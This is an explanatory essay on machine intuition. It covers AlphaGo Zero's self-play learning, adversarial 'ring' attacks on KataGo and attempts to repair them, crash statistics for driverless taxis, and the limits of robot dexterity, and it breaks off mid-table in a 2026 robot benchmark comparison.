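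The same reporter had written in 1997 that a computer champion at Go would be a sign of artificial intelligence "as good as the real thing", but he took this back in 2016. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards, could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. These are real differences from people, but they are irrelevant to whether a machine can play Go.

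A better objection was that AlphaGo's intuition may have come from human experts, since it was first trained on their moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind tested this with AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games and began by playing at random.

AlphaGo Zero uses one network both to propose moves and to estimate the winner. For each move in a practice game, it runs a search of 1,600 trials. The search usually finds a better move than the network alone would propose, so its results can serve as a teacher. After each batch of games, the program adjusts the network's settings to reduce

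(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large settings. Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's forecast of it. The squared term is large when the forecast was wrong. For each possible move, π is the share of attention it got in the search and p is the probability the network gave it, so the sum penalises the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The better network then guides the next searches, which find still better moves for it to learn from.

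After three hours the program played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to none.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day. Copying human intuition was therefore unnecessary and produced a weaker player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations they had not known. But it learned late about ladders, long zigzag chases across the board that Good had explained to complete newcomers in his article.

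Silver and colleagues also tried a later, larger version of the network without any search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, against 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui using full search. On that scale, a gap of 89 points means the weaker player should win about 37 games in 100. So the network played at close to that program's level without counting anything out, which is about as near to Dreyfus's zeroing in as one could ask of a machine. Adding search raised the rating to 5,185.

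### Why Go suited this method

The rules of Go describe the game completely, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. A move has the same effect in practice as in a championship, and both players can see the whole board. The rules also determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero had the correct result of every practice game without needing an expert. The result was for the whole game, so nobody had to judge individual moves.

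The program could also practice quickly, and its losses harmed no one. It played about 19 games a second for three days. A person who played five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play as many. Few other skills have all these advantages. A carpenter's apprentice cannot ruin a million tables to learn the trade, and no formula can score a conversation. AlphaGo's success showed that a machine can acquire something that serves the same purpose as intuition, but it did not show how a machine could do so where practice is slow and nobody can define winning.

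### The ring of stones

By 2022 the strongest freely available Go program was KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. Their program had access to the moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but not to the network's weights. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves.

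The first attacker learned a trick that made KataGo end the game too early, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The team added a rule to stop this, and the trick then failed in all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

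The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting that the team judged much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 36 games out of 50 when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and ordinary amateurs beat it.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and played it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

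### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions where the attack was already under way. This made KataGo nearly immune to the original attacker. But Wang and colleagues gave the attacker more training, and it then used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the new version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three repairs, starting with this one. A version of KataGo from May 2024 had practised on many more such positions, but a newly trained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against it, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. The researchers then tried a nine-round arms race, in which a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. The final defender beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker,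 trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The last attacker from the arms race, which had used much more computing, won 42 per cent even at 65,536.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's convolutional network, the type that LeCun's cheque reader used, went wrong on large rings because it judged groups by local features. To test this, the researchers built the third repair around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It still lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained to beat it. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that attacks a ring, and so may never correct its mistake. This is plausible,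 but nobody has yet shown that a different kind of training would prevent the weakness.

There is less evidence about other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-taught programs for small versions of poker and other games are also fragile, but the attacker in that study removed some of the program's available moves, which an opponent in Go cannot do.

### A failure of judgement or a rare case?

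Someone who still held the judgement argument could cite the ring as strong evidence. There KataGo misjudges whether a group is alive or dead, which experts were supposed to be able to sense and programs were not. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to recognise such shapes, while KataGo still misjudged them after training on many examples. Searching millions of positions helped but did not solve the problem.

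But the judgement argument was supposed to explain why machines would play Go badly. If KataGo had no substitute for intuition, strong players would beat it in ordinary games by judging ordinary positions better, and they don't. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019 to practise and analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they trained a program to look for it. KataGo judges nearly all positions better than people do and a few much worse. The rare-case argument predicts this pattern, which does not support the claim that machines cannot have judgement.

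It does make the rare-case argument more worrying. Large rings seldom come up between players who are not aiming for them, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can create one in almost every game. A car, by contrast, meets most of its strange situations by accident. KataGo's excellent results against other opponents were very weak evidence of how it would do against one who knew the weakness.

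People have blind spots too, but someone who had lost one game to a ring would watch for the next. KataGo's settings don't change between games unless somebody retrains it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while it is under attack. They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, since a program can learn to resist any particular one with little computing. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Their results apply to the methods tried up to 2024 and don't show that no method will work.

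## Was driving in traffic beyond machines?

A Go program can list every move its opponent might make, and the rules settle who has won, but driving offers neither advantage. Drivers have to guess what other people on the road will do next, often from something as slight as a car creeping forward at a junction, and few drivers could explain how they do it. Some sceptics argued that machines would fail at this because nobody could write down the rules, and others because only members of a society could pick up its customs on the road. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic in the United States and China.

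### The left turn and the customs of the road

In 2003 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, writing with Autor, classed city driving as a nonroutine task. They made the case more fully a year later in their book *The New Division of Labor*, using the example of a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver sees and hears many things at once, such as approaching cars, traffic lights, shop fronts, trees and perhaps a policeman, and has to judge where each one is and whether it is a danger. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce what the driver does. They concluded that computers at the time could not easily replace drivers, except in highly structured situations.

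Dreyfus went further, according to Lowney, and claimed that computers could never drive cars because driving depends on human skills that nobody can turn into the explicit instructions a computer needs. Both versions are unstated-rules arguments, and neither excludes a program that learns to drive from examples.

Collins thought machines could manage balance and steering, so his 2010 argument does not depend on whether anyone can write the rules for them. According to the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), he argued that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding it in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge of unspoken conventions, which are "impossible to describe in moment-to-moment detail" and differ from place to place. A cyclist at a busy junction has to catch a driver's eye in a way that secures a safe passage without provoking him. Collins observed that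 Italian drivers leave it to everyone else to cope with the unexpected, while British and American drivers react to the same behaviour with rage. In China in 2005, he was in a car whose driver crossed to the wrong side of an elevated highway and went down an entry ramp against the traffic to save a few hundred metres. The cars coming up the ramp parted to let him through, and the Chinese passengers thought nothing of it.

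Lowney reports Collins as arguing that computers would "never" drive in traffic to a destination, but Collins's own conclusion was a little weaker. He thought that nobody could foresee how to build a machine that absorbs social conventions, so it would not happen in the foreseeable future. He also anticipated the reply that people could keep updating the machine's rules as customs changed. In that case, he said, the social understanding would belong to those people, and the machine would be a puppet.

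Such doubts persisted well after driverless cars were working. In *RoboTruckers*, a draft chapter from 2021, the sociologist Karen Levy wrote that automated vehicles may struggle to know when to bend the rules of the road, and that sticking to the posted speed limit had contributed to some accidents. She thought the tacit knowledge involved "may be impossible for robots to fully grasp".

### From the desert to Phoenix

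In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest over about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best of the fifteen vehicles, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck on a bank of earth after a little over seven miles, and nobody won the money. Levy and Murnane's book came out that same year, when the most advanced self-driving vehicles could not cross a desert, let alone a busy junction.

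Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Stanley learned part of its skill from examples, so nobody had to write down what a safe track looks like. A person drove it over safe ground, and the team's software adjusted its settings until it stopped marking that ground as obstacles. During the race, Stanley's lasers found flat patches of track close by, and its software searched the camera image for ground of a similar colour further ahead. This let it drive faster than it could have with the lasers alone.

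In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air force base in California. Eleven vehicles had to obey the state's traffic law, take turns at four-way stops and merge with one another and with human-driven cars. In the qualifying rounds they also had to turn left across oncoming traffic, the manoeuvre that Levy and Murnane had chosen as their example three years earlier. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. Its builders had written much of its behaviour by hand, including rules for deciding whose turn it was at a junction. Written rules went further than the sceptics expected, but the base was close to the highly structured situation that Levy and Murnane had excluded from their claim. It had no pedestrians or cyclists, and everyone on the road knew about the robots.

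Google hired leading members of both university teams and began its own project in 2009, which became Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, date Waymo's public driverless service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. The cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to require a police report in its first million driverless miles.

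### How a driverless car makes the turn

The car first has to identify what is around it. Waymo's vehicles combine cameras and radar with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) explains. Neural networks turn these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. They learn this from millions of scenes that people have labelled, much as LeCun's network learned digits. The car also compares its sensor data with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights that the company made beforehand.

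Next, another network predicts what each road user will do. Training it requires few human labels, because a recording of a junction already shows what the cars and pedestrians did over the next several seconds. The network usually outputs a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

The planner then scores possible paths for the car itself on danger, delay and discomfort, and chooses the best. It repeats this many times a second. Suppose the car needs four seconds to turn left across a lane, and an oncoming car is 75 metres away at 15 metres a second. The oncoming car will arrive in five seconds if it keeps its speed, which leaves a second to spare. If its driver accelerates to catch the green light, it will arrive in just under four, and the paths will conflict. Suppose the network gives this a probability of 15 per cent. If the planner sets a penalty of 1,000 points for a conflict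 and one point for each second of delay, turning now has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 points and waiting six seconds has a penalty of 6, so the car waits. If the oncoming driver slows and flashes her lights, and the network cuts the probability of a conflict to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty for turning falls to one point and the car goes.

In this example people wrote the penalties and the network learned the probabilities. Nobody wrote a rule that a driver who slows and flashes her lights is giving way. The network could learn this custom from recordings in which drivers did this and then let others turn. In another country the same signal may mean "get out of my way", and a network trained on recordings from there would learn that instead. Collins was probably right that no one could list such conventions, but he did not show that a machine needs the list, or that it has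 to join the society rather than study recordings of how its members drive.

Early planners consisted mostly of hand-written rules and penalties, but developers have replaced more and more of these with networks that learn from human driving and simulated practice. Some, such as Tesla and the British company Wayve, train a single network to handle most of the steps from camera image to steering. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get out of it. Waymo researchers reported in 2018 that 30 million examples of ordinary driving were not enough for complex situations, so they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted out of position or was about to crash.

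### The record

By July 2026, Waymo's taxis operated in 11 American cities, according to TechSpot. In California alone, the company gave 1.53 million driverless rides that September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo's own safety figures, updated in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver to the end of June. The company reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

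The cars did especially well at avoiding crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where a misjudged left turn would normally be counted. They had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark. Their advantage was smaller in rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were usually the ones hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did.

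Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Their July 2026 study covers fewer miles, about 50 million between 2021 and 2024, but does not rely on Waymo's choice of human benchmark. They counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so the reduction is 68 per cent, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent.

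The two sets of results look rather different city by city. The first two columns below give the institute's rates per million miles for all police-reportable crashes, and the last two give Waymo's rates per million miles for crashes with an injury.

| City | Waymo cars, 2021–24 | Human drivers, 2021–24 | Waymo cars with injury, to June 2026 | Human benchmark with injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
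| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 3.25 |

The institute's study has too little data from Austin to show that the city is an exception, although it seems to be one and some headlines treated it as one. Waymo had driven only about 560,000 miles there without a driver and had two crashes, while human drivers would have averaged 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anything from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own count it has had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

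### Which human drivers?

Any such comparison needs a crash rate for human drivers, but the available records don't cover the same kinds of crashes for human and driverless cars. For most of this period, companies had to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo uses an official estimate that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, and raises the human rate by nearly half to compensate. Teoh and colleagues adjusted the driverless count instead. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had been an ordinary one, without expensive sensors or a company name on the door. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted the doubtful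 cases against the driverless cars.

The choice of streets matters even more. Waymo gives extra weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its taxis drive most, which are often dense and risky, while the institute used whole urban areas. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for about 40 per cent of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of area. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its benchmark but 47 per cent below the institute's. Waymo's method is reasonable, since its taxis do work in busy districts, but the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on it.

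Comparing driverless cars with the wrong crash rate can also make them look worse than they are. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless-car company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its figures should be compared with the higher number.

Empty cars bias the injury figures in the other direction, in Waymo's favour. In the institute's data, nearly half of the driverless Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 per cent rarer in Waymo's figures, and the airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

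A more basic objection, which Streetsblog USA (2026) made in its report on the study, is that the average driver sets a low standard. The human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower rate than this does not make a car "safe". Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because there are no good figures for how many miles they drive. The average is still a fair test of the argument about tacit skill, because the sceptics said that machines lacked something ordinary drivers have.

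### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers.

Let F be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. To be 95 per cent confident that driverless cars are no worse, we need n to be so large that cars with this death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without killing anyone:

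(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Because injuries are far more common, the same test for them would take only about four million injury-free miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe enough by test-driving them before release.

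Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to 275 million, but they do not settle how its death rate compares with the national rate. The formula applies only if there are no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

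The institute's local figures are a better guide to what to expect. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved. The institute found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six. If Waymo's cars had been in only one fatal crash over that distance, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, but two would fall just short of the 95 per cent standard. Waymo says it has not driven enough to make a separate claim about deaths.

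### Strange situations and remote help

Several of the worst failures of driverless cars happened in unusual situations, as the rare-case argument predicts. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The human supervisor was not watching the road.

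In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her with it. Almost any person would have known not to move the car. Cruise stopped its driverless operations later that month.

Waymo has avoided a disaster of this kind, but its cars do misread unusual situations. In 2026 it recalled almost 3,900 taxis because they could drive into freeway construction zones, TechSpot notes, and it stopped freeway trips for more than two months. In March one of its cars blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The crash statistics don't include incidents like this one because there was no collision.

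Waymo replies that a fleet driving millions of miles a week often meets situations that are rare for a single driver. Pedestrians run out from behind parked cars often enough to give the company plenty of examples to learn from, and its crash rates would be much higher if the cars handled such situations badly. This argument is persuasive for the dangers that human drivers meet over a lifetime, but less reassuring for mistakes that the whole fleet shares. When one driver misunderstands a closed lane, the problem is local, but thousands of cars running the same software may all make the same mistake, as KataGo misjudged the ring in game after game.

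The company also limits the situations its cars face. They drive only in areas it has mapped, and none of the cities in its safety figures gets much snow. A car that cannot interpret its surroundings can contact a staff member, who looks at the scene and gives it more information, but the car still does the driving. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, one for every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. In *Driverless Dreams*, Stayton (2015) had already argued that automated driving is much more of a hybrid between people and machines than most accounts suggest.

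Remote help can fail when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many also sent requests for staff to confirm this, and a backlog formed while cars sat in the road.

The cars rely on people to deal with the oddest situations and to keep up with changing customs, so someone who accepts Collins's argument could call the car a puppet and the remote staff and the engineers who retrain its networks its attendants. But a car that negotiates junctions for 200 miles between interventions is handling most of the social interaction itself. The American evidence comes from cities with wide streets and fairly strict rules, where driving is easier than in the traffic that most impressed Collins. Baidu has run taxis without drivers in the Chinese city of Wuhan since 2022, so his example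 of China no longer supports a claim of "never" either, though no comparison with local drivers there is as detailed as the American ones.

### The dates that passed

Sceptics underestimated what machines could learn, but the people building the cars expected them to handle unusual situations too soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in a taxi service by 2021, but it closed the venture in 2022 without having sold a ride in one. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. Tesla opened its first small service in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

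Demonstrations encouraged such forecasts. In 2016 an automated truck delivered 50,000 cans of beer over 120 miles of Colorado highway. *RoboTruckers* recounts that it had a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. The trip showed that the truck could follow a highway under good conditions, but gave little evidence of how it would respond if something went wrong with nobody there to help.

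The first driverless service open to the public came sixteen years after Levy and Murnane's book and covered only part of one sunny metropolitan area. Their doubts about existing methods and rapid replacement therefore held up for years. Truck drivers, their example, still do most of the work they did in 2004.

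## How far have robots come in skilled handwork?

A driverless car has to avoid hitting things, but cooks and electricians have to handle them, judging by feel how hard to squeeze a tomato or whether a plug is all the way in. Robots have worked in factories for about sixty years, and some work in biology laboratories, but most of them repeat the same movements on objects that are always in the same place. The remaining doubts are about handwork in which the objects and surroundings vary.

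In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors had been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection had built large parts of the brain for it. Picking up a cup therefore feels easy, because we don't notice how much the brain is doing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and it feels hard because we are new to it and do it badly.

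This also helps explain why people cannot describe such skills. But it gives no reason to think machines can never have them, and Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. The age of a skill is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Walking is far older than using tools, yet robots learned to walk before they could do much with their hands.

### Brooks on touch

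Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) makes the strongest recent case against robots that work with their hands as people do. Brooks cofounded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and started building humanoid robots in 1992. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. He criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla, which plan to train humanoid robots largely on video of people doing manual tasks.

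These companies hope learning from examples will do for skilled handwork what it did for speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that engineers in all three fields first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech programs, for example, usually receive sound already split into frequency bands, a technique that came from telephone engineers' work on which parts of a voice a distant listener needs. People had long been recording and sending speech, pictures and text, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it and play it back. A program that learns from video therefore gets the movements of a hand without most of what the hand felt.

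A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

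The films are good evidence that people use touch, but weaker evidence that a machine would need it. They show someone who had always relied on her fingertips and had just lost the feeling in them, and she still managed to light the match. One of Brooks's readers pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could pull the right object out of a bag they cannot see into. He is surely right about the bag, but it is harder to say how many manual jobs are like that.

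Brooks's argument is about data and hardware. It starts from nerves in the skin, but nothing in it requires a living body. He welcomes an MIT device that lets a person move a robot hand by moving their own, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. He says flatly that current approaches won't be able to learn the tasks, but he doesn't say that robots never will. He expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably uses humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

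### Goldberg's data gap

Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, believe that humanoid robots could perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it will take longer because robots lack the training data. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) starts from an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model of language and images. At 250 words a minute, day and night, that person would read 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

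Training a robot requires recordings that pair video with the commands to its motors. The largest such collection that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of activity, recorded in less than a year by people remotely operating many robots at once. A general-purpose robot would need 100,000 times as much, so at one year of data per year, he writes, it will be ready in 100,000 years.

Goldberg doesn't mean this as a forecast, since companies can buy more robots. If 10,000 robots recorded useful work around the clock, they would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. Ambi Robotics, which he cofounded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from parcel-sorting machines. He recommends that engineers take this approach, using conventional methods to make robots good enough for one job and then learning from the recordings. But parcel sorting provides little of the variety that a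 general-purpose robot would need.

The estimate assumes that a robot must train on as much robot data as a language model does on text, and this is its less certain part. A robot could perhaps learn most of what it needs to know about cups and tables from text and pictures, and only a little from moving them. Goldberg's argument concerns data and hardware, and it supports at most the conclusion that general-purpose robots won't arrive soon. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce them, and says he hopes to live to see them.

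### How a robot learns to fold a towel

Most current robot models learn first from demonstrations. An operator moves a control device, often a copy of the robot's arms, and the robot makes the same movements. If she folds a towel 200 times, taking 20 seconds each time, and a computer records the camera images and motor commands ten times a second, the result is 40,000 examples of images paired with commands. A neural network then learns to match her commands, much as the cheque reader learned to match labels.

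Many developers start from a network that has already learned from text and images, then train it on demonstrations from many robots. They call the result a vision-language-action model. The starting network may already connect the word "lemon" with yellow fruit, so the demonstrations mainly have to teach it how to move. Other developers use networks that also learn to predict how a scene will change.

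Copying has the same weakness in robots as in cars. If the gripper lands slightly off the towel's corner, the scene no longer quite matches any in the recordings, so the next command may be worse, and the error grows. Operators also can't teach a robot to respond to forces they can't feel. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that operators usually get no force feedback at the wrist and have little control over individual fingers. Holson estimates from videos that they work to within one to three centimetres, which is precise enough for towels.

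A robot can also learn by trial and error. It tries different commands, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the commands that led to a good score. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, but a robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need more than nine years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The robot would also break things, and someone would have to put the towel back after each attempt.

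Simulation avoids these problems if the simulator is accurate. Goldberg says that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Go has exact rules, whereas a simulator of handwork depends on quantities that engineers can only estimate. Friction is the simplest example. Two fingers that each press on a glass with force N can hold it up only if

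2μN ≥ mg,

where m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.3, each must press with 4.9. A robot that had learned in simulation to press with 3.5 newtons would never drop the dry glass and would always drop the wet one.

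Real contact is more complicated than this formula. The force on a finger is zero until it touches the glass, then rises steeply, so a position error of less than a millimetre can determine whether the glass slips. Friction also changes as surfaces shift and deform. Soft objects are even harder for robots to handle. A block on a table rests on one of six sides, but a towel can bunch up in countless ways, and each tug changes its shape again.

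### The cube and the fifty steps

In a well-known attempt to get around the inaccuracy of simulators, OpenAI reported in 2019 that it had trained a neural network to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn the handling. It practised entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, while the researchers kept varying the simulated cube's size, weight, friction and other properties. They hoped that a network that could cope with thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations would also cope with the real world.

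The real robot hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. But it solved only two of ten cubes with the hardest scrambles, and six of ten that needed about half as many moves. The hardest scrambles took 43 successful moves in a row, including those that turned over the whole cube, so a hand that succeeded at each move 96 per cent of the time would finish about one cube in five.

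The same arithmetic applies to any long task. If a job has fifty steps, the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 99 per cent, and one failure ruins the job, then the probability of finishing is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60 per cent. Raising this to 95 per cent requires 99.9 per cent at every step, which means ten times fewer failures. This is why a robot can look nearly perfect in a short film and still be useless for assembling furniture.

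People constantly make small mistakes and still finish, because they notice and fix them, for example by taking out a screw that has gone in crooked. If the robot could detect and repair nine out of ten of its failures, only one step in a thousand would go irreparably wrong, and its chance of finishing would again be about 95 per cent. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore help as much as learning to be precise. Parcel-sorting machines instead rely on people to recover. Goldberg says Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps out.

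### Tests in 2026

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a hard test that did not depend on the companies' own results. The researchers come mostly from universities, and a non-profit foundation maintains the rankings. They trained ten robot models on the benchmark's own demonstrations and gave each model ten trials at each of 18 tasks on real two-armed robots. The best, a 2025 model called π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its 180 trials, and the worst never succeeded. Several models could stack bowls at least half the time, but none plugged in a charger or capped a pen, despite a hundred combined attempts at each.

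Expert operators controlled the same robots remotely and succeeded every time. They each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to collect the training data, so the result doesn't show how well ordinary people would do. Their success shows that the arms and grippers were good enough for all 18 tasks, and that the robots lacked good control. It also weakens the case that touch is indispensable, because operators of such equipment get at best crude touch feedback, as Brooks himself points out. They must have managed largely by eye, although their brains had learned about objects through touch.

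The rankings also include 42 simulated tasks. The best model in July scored 8.8 per cent on them, and expert operators scored 76 per cent. By early November the top entry had reached 68.9 per cent.

A different approach produced the best results on real robots. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a paper from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to control an arm with a two-finger gripper. The model looks at the camera images, writes a short program to move the arm, runs it, looks again and revises its plan. The researchers gave it no demonstrations of the tasks, no practice at them and no ready-made routines for grasping or placing. They compared it with π0.5 and a newer robot model, FLUX 3 Action, on twelve tasks of their own design, with nine trials each. The table shows each model's successes out of nine on six of the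 tasks, and Claude's average time when it succeeded.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | General model | Time of general model |
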